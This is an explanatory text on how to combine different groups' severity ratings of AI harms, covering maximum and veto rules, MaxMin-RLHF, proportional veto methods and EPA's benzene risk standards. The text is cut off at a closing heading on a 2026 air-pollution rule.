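### Why the highest average is too high

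A group's average rating from a small sample can be too high or too low by chance, and the maximum rule tends to select one that is too high, even when raters are honest and well informed.

Suppose that two groups have the same true average severity, and that each has *n* raters whose individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. Each group's average then has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of √2 × σ/√*n*. If the gap is normally distributed, its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The higher average equals the midpoint between the two averages plus half the gap. Since the midpoint is correct on average, the maximum has an upward bias of half the average gap, or about 0.56 × σ/√*n*.

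With more groups, the formula is

expected maximum = μ + *c* × σ/√*n*,

where *c* depends only on the number of groups. Here are the results for σ = 2:

| Number of groups | *c* | Excess with 25 raters per group | Excess with one rater per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

Having 30 groups with one rater each is realistic, since DIVE has about one rating per group for a single image. If the scale runs from 0 to 10, the cap at 10 would reduce this figure only slightly. The number of groups matters less than their size. Going from 10 to 30 groups raises the excess by about a third, while quadrupling the number of raters in each group halves it.

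Suppose 10 groups of 25 people rate Harm Y, and the true average in each group is 4.8, just below the action threshold of 5. The expected maximum is 5.4, and at least one group's average will be above 5 about 97% of the time. The developer will therefore almost always withhold the feature, although no group's true average reaches the threshold. The mean of all 250 ratings would exceed 5 only about 6% of the time.

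Unequal group sizes create a further problem. If nine groups have 100 raters each, a tenth has five, and all ten share the same true average, the smallest group will have the highest measured average about 37% of the time, compared with 10% if the groups were the same size. A decision-maker might conclude that small minorities are especially sensitive when their averages were only measured less precisely.

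The maximum is least reliable when the groups nearly agree, and its bias almost disappears when one group's true score is far above the others'. For X, E's true score is five points above the next group's, so another group will hardly ever score highest by chance.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum group size. To keep the expected excess below 0.2 points when σ is 2, each group needs about 240 raters if there are 10 groups, and about 420 if there are 30. Recruiting that many raters is expensive, and dropping groups that are too small may exclude the people the maximum rule is meant to protect.

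Multilevel models keep small groups but pull their scores toward the overall average. In a simple version,

adjusted score = *m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*) × (group score − *m*),

where *m* is the average of the group scores and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups. If the groups truly agree, τ is zero and every adjusted score equals the average, which removes the bias. The fewer raters a group has, the more its score moves.

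Homan and colleagues used more complex models of this kind, which handle overlapping groups such as women and South Asian raters. Only 10 of their 252 raters identified as Indigenous, so even a minimum group size of 25 would have excluded that group. In these models, Indigenous and South Asian raters appeared to respond especially strongly to how harmful a conversation was.

τ is hard to choose. Suppose six members of E rate X at 9 and σ is 2. If the decision-maker estimates τ from the five group scores for X, it is about 2.8 and E's adjusted score is 8.6. If the decision-maker instead estimates τ from many harms on which the groups mostly agree, it might be 0.5, and E's adjusted score falls to 5.5, barely above the action threshold and well below E's refusal line of 7. A model that works well for typical harms can therefore obscure the rare harm on which a group differs sharply.

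Confidence bounds don't change the scores but require stronger evidence. With 10 groups of 25 raters, the developer could act only if some group's average is above 6.03. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below about 5% when every group's true score is 5 or lower. For a group of six, the average would have to be above 7.1, and E's score of 9 would still exceed that. A more cautious developer could instead release the feature only if every group's average is clearly below 5. Small groups would then block more features, simply because their scores are uncertain. The right bound depends on whether wrongly releasing the feature is worse than wrongly withholding it.

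As with the equal-weight mean, the decision-maker should fix the groups in advance. Splitting a group can never lower the maximum of the group averages, because at least one part will have an average at least as high as the whole group's. Someone who wants to stop a feature can therefore keep splitting groups until one group's average exceeds the threshold.

Algorithms that form groups from the ratings can have the same effect unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that researchers often cluster annotators by demographics or by inferred preference patterns. Suppose people's ratings have a true average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2, and an algorithm puts the higher half of the ratings in one group. That group averages 6.4, although the split may be due only to chance. A sensible precaution is to form the groups with one set of ratings and calculate their scores from another.

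### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off principle to chatbot training. It fits a separate reward model to each group's preferences instead of one model to everyone's. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm alternates between assigning annotators to groups and refitting the reward models. The method then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

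The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Simulated preferences favoured positive reviews in 80% of the data and short ones in the other 20%. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews without keeping them short, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. This was an easy test because a review can be both positive and short. A hard test would be one in which helping the worst-off group makes everyone else much worse off.

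The second test used Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. The figures show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Simulated group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
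| Pair 2, majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

"Majority" and "minority" refer to the groups in the 10 to 1 case. MaxMin-RLHF beat the single reward model trained on such unequal data by 10 to 15 points for the minority, with no visible loss for the majority. But its reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of people from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column. In that comparison, the minority's gain is 8 points in one pair and 2 to 3 in the others. With only 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

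*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeats the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell, and served it roughly as well as the majority only when that share reached about 20%. The cause is again small samples, since each group's reward model learns only from that group's data and a small group's model is therefore inaccurate. Group E, with 6% of the population, would be far below 20%.

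Their alternative learns a set of common traits from everyone's data and estimates only the weight each group gives each trait. It improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. Like a multilevel model, it works best if the small group's concerns resemble other people's. If only E's members care about something, such as the meaning of a traditional marking, the other groups' data will probably contain little information about it.

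Later work has explored rules less extreme than the maximum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min training as the limit of a family of rules, much as the maximum is the limit of the power formula. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adjusted each group's weight according to how well the model had served it so far. This was the fairest of the methods tested and still gave competitive scores for the worst-served group. But the researchers used a small model, and they concede that the groups may have been relatively easy to reconcile on the survey questions tested.

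## The veto: letting any group block

A veto rule blocks an option if any group's score is above that group's own refusal line. The maximum rule also lets one group determine the result, but that result is a score, so a developer can rank the 9 for harm X against other harms or decide that a feature's benefits outweigh it. Under a veto rule, group E's refusal blocks the feature, however useful it is.

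The two rules lead to the same release decisions if all groups share one refusal line and the action threshold equals that line. At least one score is then above the line exactly when the highest score is. They can differ if each group has its own line. Here, the action threshold is still 5 and every refusal line is 7 unless the table gives another:

| Case | Maximum rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
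| Harm X (E's score is 9) | withheld | E blocks |
| Harm X, E's line is 9.5 | withheld | released |
| Harm Y (every score is 4.8) | released | released |
| Harm Y, D's line is 4.5 | released | D blocks |

Group E finds the harm grave but accepts it because its refusal line is 9.5, perhaps set that high because its members would use the feature a lot. Group D has a line of 4.5 and refuses a middling harm, perhaps on principle. A refusal line can therefore reflect things that a severity score leaves out, and one group's numbers may not mean the same as another's.

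Each group still needs a way to decide whether to block. If E decides by comparing its average score with its threshold, it may not block even though some of its members would. The veto therefore protects groups from each other without protecting a minority within a group.

### Consent, rights and permanent minorities

One argument for a veto is that people who must approve a decision before it takes effect never have to bear a harm they didn't accept. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh this protection against its price. They imagine someone who chooses a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up, and who expects two kinds of cost:

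- External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must.
- Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and soar near unanimity.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, adds that if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want to require everyone's consent.

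Suppose *k* of 10 groups must agree to each new feature. Let the external cost be *h* × (10 − *k*), where *h* measures how badly a decision can hurt a group, and let the decision-making cost be 10 / (11 − *k*).

| Groups that must agree | Total cost if *h* = 1 | Total cost if *h* = 3 | Total cost if *h* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| 8 | **5.3** | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| 9 | 6.0 | **8.0** | 11.0 |
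| 10 (any group can veto) | 10.0 | 10.0 | **10.0** |

As the possible damage grows, the least burdensome rule changes from requiring eight of the ten groups to agree to requiring all ten. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude that when a decision would change people's established rights, someone who could suffer severe damage will insist on a rule close to unanimity. This supports a veto for grave harms, but not for every harm that a group dislikes.

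Permanent minorities have a further reason to want a veto. Most people can live with a rule that sometimes goes against them, because they expect to win on other occasions. But if a developer plans 20 features, each with a harm like X that falls on E, and decides by the population-weighted mean, it will release all 20. E loses every time, and no later decision makes up for it.

A veto can also follow from a right. If a community is entitled to decide how others use its sacred markings, its refusal settles the question, just as a patient's refusal settles whether a surgeon may operate. It doesn't matter how mild other people find the use. But this argument supports a veto only for the community that holds the right, so it doesn't justify letting every group block every feature.

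### Hold-outs and the status quo

When everyone must agree, each person's consent becomes valuable. Buchanan and Tullock compare it to a monopoly over an essential resource, and they expect the most stubborn people to gain the most. For example, E might honestly rate a harm at 5, below its refusal line of 7, but still announce a refusal. It could then withdraw the refusal in return for money or an unrelated concession.

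Exaggeration is harder to detect under a veto than under the maximum rule. To block a feature under the maximum rule, E would have to give a higher score, which others could compare with its scores for similar harms. Under a veto, E can lower its refusal line, and only E knows what it is willing to accept. Lowering the line to block a particular feature would probably be harder if groups had to set their lines for broad types of harm before hearing about any feature.

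A veto also favours whoever benefits from the status quo. Translators who expect to lose work to a translation feature could block it by calling its errors unacceptable. If the feature is already on the market and the veto applies to changes, a group that profits from it could block its withdrawal, even if it harms a minority that could have vetoed its launch.

### How honest mistakes cause deadlock

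Vetoes can block harmless options even if nobody exaggerates. A group may misunderstand a description, or its sample may happen to include unusually worried people. If each of *n* groups wrongly refuses a harmless option with probability *q*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group blocks it is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* at 5%, at least one of 10 groups blocks a harmless option 40% of the time, and at least one of 30 does so 79% of the time. Keeping the overall rate at 5% with 30 groups would require each group to err only about 0.17% of the time. But mistakes are not always independent. If several groups refuse because of the same misleading news report, their errors coincide, and the overall rate is lower than the formula gives.

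### When rights conflict

Vetoes can also rule out every option. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* retells Amartya Sen's paradox about two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

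Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude can reject the outcome in which he reads it, because he prefers that nobody does. Lewd can reject the outcome in which nobody reads it, because he would rather read it himself. The remaining outcome is that Lewd reads the book, but both men would prefer Prude to read it. Individual rights and unanimous preferences together therefore rule out every outcome.

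A content filter could cause a similar conflict. Suppose it removes slurs against one group but also deletes harmless posts in another group's dialect. The first group rejects any platform without the filter, and the dialect's speakers reject any platform with it, so no choice satisfies both. If groups can veto only new features, the dialect's speakers win simply because the filter doesn't exist yet.

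### Ways to limit a veto

The simplest limit is to require more than one objecting group. This sharply reduces false alarms, here again with independent mistakes 5% of the time:

| Groups needed to block | Harmless options blocked, 10 groups | Harmless options blocked, 30 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 79% |
| 2 | 9% | 45% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% |

It also weakens hold-outs. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also by Buchanan and Tullock, describes a "20 per cent protest rule" that some towns use for exceptions to zoning plans. Blocking an exception takes the owners of a fifth of the nearby properties, so one owner can't do it alone. An owner who turns down compensation may get nothing if too few neighbours join the protest. The drawback is that a group can't block a harm that it alone refuses. Only E refuses harm X, so if two groups must object, the developer can release the feature.

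A voting rule can also separate doubts from refusals. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) analyse a vote on a reform in which each voter can answer yes, no or veto. The reform passes if a majority says yes and nobody vetoes. In their model, some voters lose from the reform whatever happens, while the others share a goal but have different, imperfect information about whether the reform serves it.

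Under ordinary unanimity, every "no" is a veto, so one voter with misleading information can stop a good reform. If voters can instead answer yes, no or veto, those who are certain to lose from the reform use the veto. The rest usually vote yes or no according to their information, and veto only if the information is strongly lopsided. Bouton and colleagues prove that this system protects minorities as well as unanimity does and leaves nobody worse off.

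Reserving the veto for harms that groups are sure about can prevent many wrongful blocks. Suppose 11 groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly doubting a harmless feature. If every doubt counts as a veto, they block the feature 43% of the time, compared with less than once in 100,000 times if doubts count only as "no" votes. But this assumes that groups use the veto only when they are sure. A group that wants to bargain can still veto anything, and the model doesn't include bargaining.

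A refusal can also delay a release instead of blocking it. The developer might have three months to change the feature or explain it better before the objecting group is asked again. If only a second refusal by the same group blocks the feature, and the group's mistakes are independent each time, 10 groups wrongly block 2.5% of harmless features and 30 groups block 7%. But a mistake caused by a persistent misunderstanding will recur, and if the veto is purely temporary, a determined developer can wait for it to expire.

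Finally, a rule can limit who has a veto. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) tests ways of using language models to grade AI-generated treatment plans for type 2 diabetes. In one version, the model plays three judges: one assesses whether the plan fits the patient's details, one whether the treatment is appropriate and one whether it is safe. If the safety score is at or below a cutoff, it becomes the final score. Otherwise the final score is the average of all three.

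For example, with a cutoff of 20 out of 100, if the safety judge gives a score of 10 and the other two judges give 90 and 85, the final score is 10 instead of the average, 62. The other two judges cannot veto, however low their scores are. In the experiment, the type of prompt changed average scores by only about 0.1 points, while switching between some of the grading models changed them by 13. However, averages don't show whether the veto caught the rare dangerous plan, and Baek and colleagues did not test that separately.

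A narrower rule gives a veto only to the group that a harm targets. If that group wrongly vetoes 5% of the time, the overall false-alarm rate is also 5%, however many other groups are surveyed. This rule fits the argument from rights, but someone has to decide which group is the target, and that is difficult when nobody intended the harm.

### Moulin's proportional veto

Moulin proposed another limit in 1981, which gives larger coalitions more vetoes. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out the rule. If there are *m* options and *n* people, a coalition of *t* people can block

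⌈*m* × *t* / *n*⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A coalition's share of the vetoes is therefore close to its share of the people. An option is out if some coalition agrees on a set of better options and has enough vetoes to block everything else. The options that remain make up the proportional veto core.

In their opening example, 60 people prefer option *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, while 40 prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. A majority vote chooses *a*. Under the proportional veto:

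- The 40 have ⌈3 × 0.4⌉ − 1 = 1 veto, which is enough to block *a*.
- All 100 together have two vetoes and prefer *b* to *c*, so *c* is out as well.
- The 60 would need two vetoes to force the choice of *a*, but they have only one, so *b* survives.

Whether *b* is better depends on what is being chosen. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that a president opposed by 60% of the public would struggle to govern. But if the choice is between meeting times, *a* would leave the hall half-empty, and if it is between settlements of an armed conflict, *a* probably wouldn't stop the violence.

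The proportional veto avoids two problems of an ordinary veto. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives, so it cannot deadlock. Coalitions also form around shared objections, so nobody has to divide people into groups beforehand, and merging or splitting groups cannot give anyone a veto or take one away.

However, the rule may leave many options unblocked. With few options and a very large number of people whose preferences are random, about half of the options remain on average. Another rule must then choose among them.

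The proportional veto also gives little power to small groups. Group E, with 6% of the population, can't block anything if there are 16 options, because ⌈16 × 0.06⌉ − 1 is 0. It can block one if there are 17. If the only options are to release a feature or withhold it, a coalition needs more than half of the population to block either, so the proportional veto becomes majority rule and can't protect E in a yes-or-no decision about harm X.

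Even with 17 versions of a feature, E can block only one. That is enough if one version has harm X and the other 16 are harmless, but not if 16 have harm X. The result therefore depends on who writes the list, and a developer could weaken E's veto by adding near-copies of the version it wants to release.

### Collective consent

Moulin's guarantee that some option survives doesn't help if that option is unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, described here with three people and four versions of a feature. Each person ranks a different version last and rejects it, while the other two accept it. All three also reject the fourth version, which each ranks second to last. Each person uses their one veto on their worst version, so only the fourth version, which everyone rejects, survives.

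To avoid such results, Dong and colleagues ask people both to rank the options and to mark which ones they accept. The outcome can be all of the options, some of them or none. They identify three reasons for society to withhold consent from an option:

1. Too few people accept it.
2. It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
3. A clearly better option is available.

A simple approval threshold, such as half of the population, deals with the first reason. For the second, they propose the Disapproval Veto Core, in which a coalition of *t* people out of *n* blocks an option if none of its members accepts the option and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − *t*/*n* of the options to it.

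In the example with 60 and 40 people, suppose the 60 accept *a* and *b*, and the 40 accept *b* and *c*.

| Option | Who rejects it | Share of options they all prefer to it | Share they need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | the 40 | 67% | more than 60% | blocked |
| *b* | nobody | none | none | kept |
| *c* | the 60 | 67% | more than 40% | blocked |

A majority threshold would keep *a*, because 60% accept it. If the other 40% also accepted *a*, they could not block it, even though it would still be their last choice. This is the main change from Moulin's rule, which lets people block an option they would accept.

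The Disapproval Veto Core has the opposite weakness to a majority threshold. It can keep an option that most people reject, because the objectors may not agree on what would be better. Suppose 60 of 100 people reject an option, but they all prefer only 30% of the options on the list to it. A coalition of 60 needs to agree on more than 40%, so they can't block it. Smaller coalitions may agree on more alternatives, but they also need a larger share.

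Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which replaces *n* in the formula with the number of people who accept the option. Here, 40 people accept it, so the required share is 1 − 60/40, which is below zero, and the 60 objectors can block the option whatever else they disagree about. The same happens whenever objectors outnumber supporters. The rule automatically rejects any option that nobody accepts, so it would reject all four versions in the three-person example.

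Small minorities gain little from the change. If everybody outside a coalition accepts an option, the coalition can veto a share *t*/(*n* − *t*) of the list instead of *t*/*n*. This raises the share from 30% to 43% for a coalition of 30% of the population, but only from 6% to 6.4% for E. Doubling everyone's veto power would also ensure that every surviving option has majority support, but it would double the power of the smallest coalitions too.

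Neither version helps E when there is only one proposal. No coalition can prefer another option, so the Disapproval Veto Core keeps the proposal even if everyone rejects it. The approval-weighted version blocks it only if more people reject it than accept it.

### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five collections of preferences:

- CoVal contains people's rankings of four AI-generated answers to ethical questions. People could also flag answers as unacceptable.
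- The political data come from surveys about real elections.
- The kidney data use 301 people's views on which patients should get priority for a transplant. The researchers applied these views to 100 invented patients at a time.
- The Moral Machine data treat 137 countries as voters on 100 invented policies for self-driving cars, based on an online experiment about traffic dilemmas.
- The synthetic data contain computer-generated preferences of 50 voters over five options.

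The table shows how often the two simpler rules failed by the other's standard.

| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold keeps an option that a minority should be able to block | Disapproval Veto Core keeps an option that less than half accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |

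The approval-weighted version had neither failure in any dataset, because its definition rules out both. The simpler rules fail often enough to matter. In CoVal, the dataset closest to judgments about AI harms, a majority threshold overrode a minority's proportional veto in about one case in six.

None of these rules deals with the third reason for withholding consent. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone, but in 132 of those the approval-weighted version still kept an answer that someone rejected. Dong and colleagues add a filter based on pairwise comparisons, which removed all such answers but left little more than one option on average in the kidney data. A filter this strict makes sense if a developer needs only one acceptable version, but not if it wants to know every version it may release.

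The data are limited evidence about severity. In the kidney, Moral Machine and synthetic data, the researchers or their computer models determined which options people would accept. Many people in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, although a veto depends on their least favourite options. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone answers truthfully, so the results don't show how well the rules would work if a group exaggerated to get its way.

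### Finding statements that few would veto

A proportional veto needs many options, and language models can write as many as necessary if the options are texts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to improve on the Habermas machine, an AI tool that drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. The Habermas machine chooses between drafts with a voting rule that favours majorities.

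They illustrate the danger with 99 neutral drafts, which everyone finds equally good, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, it wins. Under a proportional veto, the minority can block that draft because it is such a small part of the list. The source of the drafts must still be acceptable to everyone, because if most drafts were insulting, the minority could block only some of them.

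The method of Chooi and colleagues is simple:

1. A language model writes a large number of statements.
2. A randomly chosen person removes the statement they like least.
3. Another random choice follows, and so on, until one statement is left.

The final statement is very likely to be in or near the proportional veto core. The number of statements needed depends on how near it must be, not on the size of the population. Halving the permitted distance takes roughly four times as many statements.

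Chooi and colleagues measure this distance by how much larger the share of preferred options would have to be before no coalition could block a statement. They simulated 100 voters and 100 statements on each of six political topics, and gave each voting rule 20 of each. On abortion, the average distance was 0.08 percentage points for a veto-based method, 1.1 for the Habermas machine's rule and 8.7 for choosing the statement with the most first-place votes, which was worse than the 6.1 for choosing a statement at random.

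The Habermas machine's rule therefore came close to the core too, at least on average. The veto-based method also has an advantage in this test because it is designed to find statements in the core.

On abortion, a language model that wrote its own compromise from the 20 statements and the voters' rankings had an average distance of 0.3 points. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the distance rose to 19.8, while the veto-based method stayed at 0.13. The model's compromise apparently didn't fit those voters, even though it had their rankings. Since another language model played the voters, real people might disagree in ways the experiment missed.

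For AI harms, this approach seems best suited to problems such as deciding how a chatbot should answer a divisive question, because a developer can generate hundreds of possible answers and let people remove the worst.

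## How risk regulators weigh the most exposed person against the whole population

Regulators of pollution, radiation and food have long dealt with harms that fall heavily on a few people and lightly on many. They mostly combine estimated risks, such as the chance that someone living near a factory will get cancer, rather than opinions about how bad cancer is, so their figures can't show how to score a severity judgment. But the form of their rules is relevant, because regulators too had to choose whether to limit the highest value, the total, or both.

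### Four proposals for benzene

In 1987, a US federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set limits for hazardous air pollutants in two steps. The agency first had to decide what level of risk was "safe" or "acceptable", without considering cost. It then had to set the legal limit at that level or lower, to provide "an ample margin of safety", and could consider cost and feasibility at this stage. The court let the agency choose how to measure acceptable risk.

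EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988) proposed four ways to take the first step. Risk here means the added chance of getting cancer over a lifetime.

| Approach | What counts as acceptable | Closest rule for severity scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | no fixed limit; officials weigh all the health evidence case by case | none |
| B | at most one cancer case a year from each type of source | the sum |
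| C | a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person | the maximum |
| D | a risk of at most 1 in a million for the most exposed person | the maximum, with a lower threshold |

For approach B, officials multiply each level of risk by the number of people who face it, add the products and divide by 70 years. The result is the average risk times the number of people, so unlike a mean, it grows with the population.

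EPA saw two advantages in counting cases: the total reflects the burden on public health, and errors in it partly cancel out. For example, the expected number of cases is the same whether one person lives in a house for 70 years or ten people live there in turn, but the highest individual risk is very different. The argument for approaches C and D was that nobody should face a high risk, and that it is unfair for a person's protection to depend on how many others are in the same position.

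Approach B could leave a few people at high risk. Four types of source the agency examined would have passed, although their most exposed neighbours faced risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Coal-fired boilers would have failed because around 200 million people lived near one, even though each person's risk was below 1 in a million.

The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of measure. In preliminary assessments of 1,878 sources of carcinogens, about two thirds already met a limit of 1 in 10,000, but only about 15% met a limit of 1 in a million. Around 40% would have had to cut their emissions by at least 99% to meet the stricter limit. Some of the largest piles of uranium waste could not have met it even if covered with soil, because ordinary soil gives off enough radon to exceed it.

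### Why EPA refused to rely on one measure

The final decision, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combined parts of all four approaches. A risk to the most exposed person was presumed acceptable up to about 1 in 10,000. Officials could raise or lower this limit after considering the expected number of cases, the number of people at each level of risk, other health effects and the quality of the evidence. In the second step, the agency would try to bring the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

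The agency reasoned that any single measure leaves out something important. The highest individual risk doesn't show how many people face it. In the 1988 proposal, EPA suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 might be acceptable if one person faced it but not if 1,000 did. The total risk across the population doesn't show whether the danger is concentrated on a few people or spread over millions. Neither number shows how strong the evidence behind it is. Two chemicals can have the same estimated risk even when one is a known human carcinogen and the evidence against the other comes from a few animal tests.

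The agency's survey of risks that society already tolerates did not produce a single limit either, because the lifetime risks ranged from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million. In public comments, industry mostly favoured approach A, many private citizens, state agencies and public interest groups favoured D, and nobody favoured B.

EPA acknowledged that the public may find flexible, case-by-case decisions hard to understand, and that such decisions can look inconsistent. Its treatment of plants that recover by-products from coke production is an example. Their existing risk was 7 in 1,000 for the most exposed person, with about two cases a year. Approach A in the 1988 proposal would have accepted that risk, but the 1989 decision rejected it. EPA then accepted a risk of 2 in 10,000 after controls, twice its benchmark, because it believed that the estimate was too high and that only about 100 people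 faced a risk above the benchmark.

### The two steps for storage tanks

The decision on benzene storage tanks shows how the measures worked together. EPA compared the existing situation with two sets of controls:

| | Existing situation | Chosen controls | Stricter controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the most exposed person | 4 to 40 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| People with a risk above 1 in a million | 900,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
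| Expected cancer cases | one every 10 to 20 years | one every 25 years | one every 33 years |
| Extra cost per year, in 1982 dollars | none | $0.1 million | a further $1.2 million |

In the first step, the upper estimate for the most exposed person was four times the benchmark, so a strict maximum rule would have rejected the existing situation. The agency accepted it for two reasons. First, the upper estimate assumed that every tank at the worst plants had an old, leaky type of seal, and relied on a flawed test of those seals. Second, even if the estimate was right, only about ten of the 70 million people in the model faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more.

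In the second step, the agency required better seals anyway, because they were cheap and reduced the risk further. It rejected the stricter controls as too expensive for what they would achieve. The chosen controls work out to roughly $2 million to $10 million per case prevented, and the stricter ones to roughly $120 million. The agency considered such comparisons but declined to adopt a fixed price per case.

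No single row of the table would have been enough. The maximum risk is the same under both sets of controls, although the stricter set would lower the risk to below 1 in a million for another 20,000 people. An average would have almost completely hidden the risk to the most exposed people. One case every 25 years among 70 million people is an average lifetime risk of 1 in 25 million, but the most exposed person's risk is 750 times as high.

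### Is the most exposed person real?

Limits on the risk to a highly exposed person are common in US regulation. The workplace safety agency has generally treated a cancer risk above 1 in 1,000 for any worker as significant. One objection is that the person in these calculations may not exist. EPA's benzene estimates assumed that someone breathes the most polluted air near an industrial plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. Plants often close sooner, and people move house, go to work and spend time indoors. Commenters proposed assuming 4 to 22 hours a day for 15 to 35 years instead.

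EPA replied that some plants operate for longer than average, so using the average would understate the highest possible risk. Shortening the exposure also assumes that people breathe clean air everywhere else. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) partly supports this reply. People who move may go from one polluted area to another, and those with little money may be less able to move. The Council recommended keeping a lifetime of exposure as the default unless local evidence supported something else.

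Another objection is that cautious assumptions compound. Suppose an estimate combines three independent quantities, such as breathing rate, years of residence and hours at home, and sets each at its 95th percentile. Only one person in 8,000 exceeds all three values. The estimate may describe almost nobody, and officials won't know how extreme it is.

In 1992, EPA's exposure guidelines replaced the most exposed individual with "high-end" estimates, which lie above the 90th percentile but no higher than the person at greatest risk. The National Research Council found this too vague and recommended a percentile that depends on the number of people, *N*:

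percentile = 100 × (*N* − 1) / *N*.

For a population of 1,000 people, the formula uses the 99.9th percentile of exposure, and for a million people it uses the 99.9999th. The result is the most likely exposure of the most exposed person in a real population, so the estimate has a clear meaning even if nobody can identify that person.

The estimates may still be too low for people who are unusually susceptible. The National Research Council criticized EPA for treating everyone as equally susceptible to cancer, although studies suggested that about 5% of people might be around 25 times as susceptible as the average person. The person who breathes the most benzene may therefore not be the person in most danger. Committee members disagreed about whether to multiply individual risks by ten to allow for differences in susceptibility.

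### Does the number of people matter?

The law professor Matthew Adler presses a more basic objection. Adler (2005), in *Against "individual risk"*, describes three hazards that each give every exposed person a 1-in-a-million chance of dying:

| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A workplace chemical | 1 million | 1 |
| A chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 |

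A limit on individual risk treats all three alike, although the dump will almost certainly kill nobody and the drinking water will almost certainly kill many people. Adler concludes that regulators need a measure that reflects the size of the population. The maximum rule for severity scores also ignores group size.

Adler also objects that agencies treat individual risk as a frequency, meaning how often people with a certain exposure would get cancer. Adler thinks a regulator who wants to improve people's lives should instead use probabilities that express how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome.

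Defenders of individual limits can reply that these limits protect people whom regulators would leave at high risk if they considered only the total harm to the population. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) reports the argument that everyone is entitled to some minimum protection from toxic chemicals they did not choose to be exposed to. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, compared this to laws against housing discrimination, which protect people equally even if they belong to a small minority.

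Totals also depend on how officials divide up the sources. Rosenthal and colleagues imagine 250 toxic waste sites that each cause 0.8 cancer cases a year. Every site would meet a limit of one case a year, but together they would cause 200. This resembles the problem of choosing groups for an equal-weight mean, except that officials are dividing sources rather than people.

Some risk analysts have proposed limiting the product of individual risk and the expected number of cases. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 in 10,000, which a hazard would reach with an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 and one expected case. The rule permits a higher individual risk when fewer cases are expected. They find this intuitively appealing but mathematically arbitrary. It also protects isolated people poorly. If officials count cases over a lifetime, the only person living near a plant could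 face a risk of 1 in 100, because the expected number of cases would also be 0.01 and the product would just meet the limit.

The benzene decision answers much of Adler's objection and keeps the minimum protection, because officials look at the total as well as the maximum. But its limit for individuals is only presumptive. The ten people near the storage tanks could reasonably have objected that their small number counted against them.

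### The air-pollution rule in 2026

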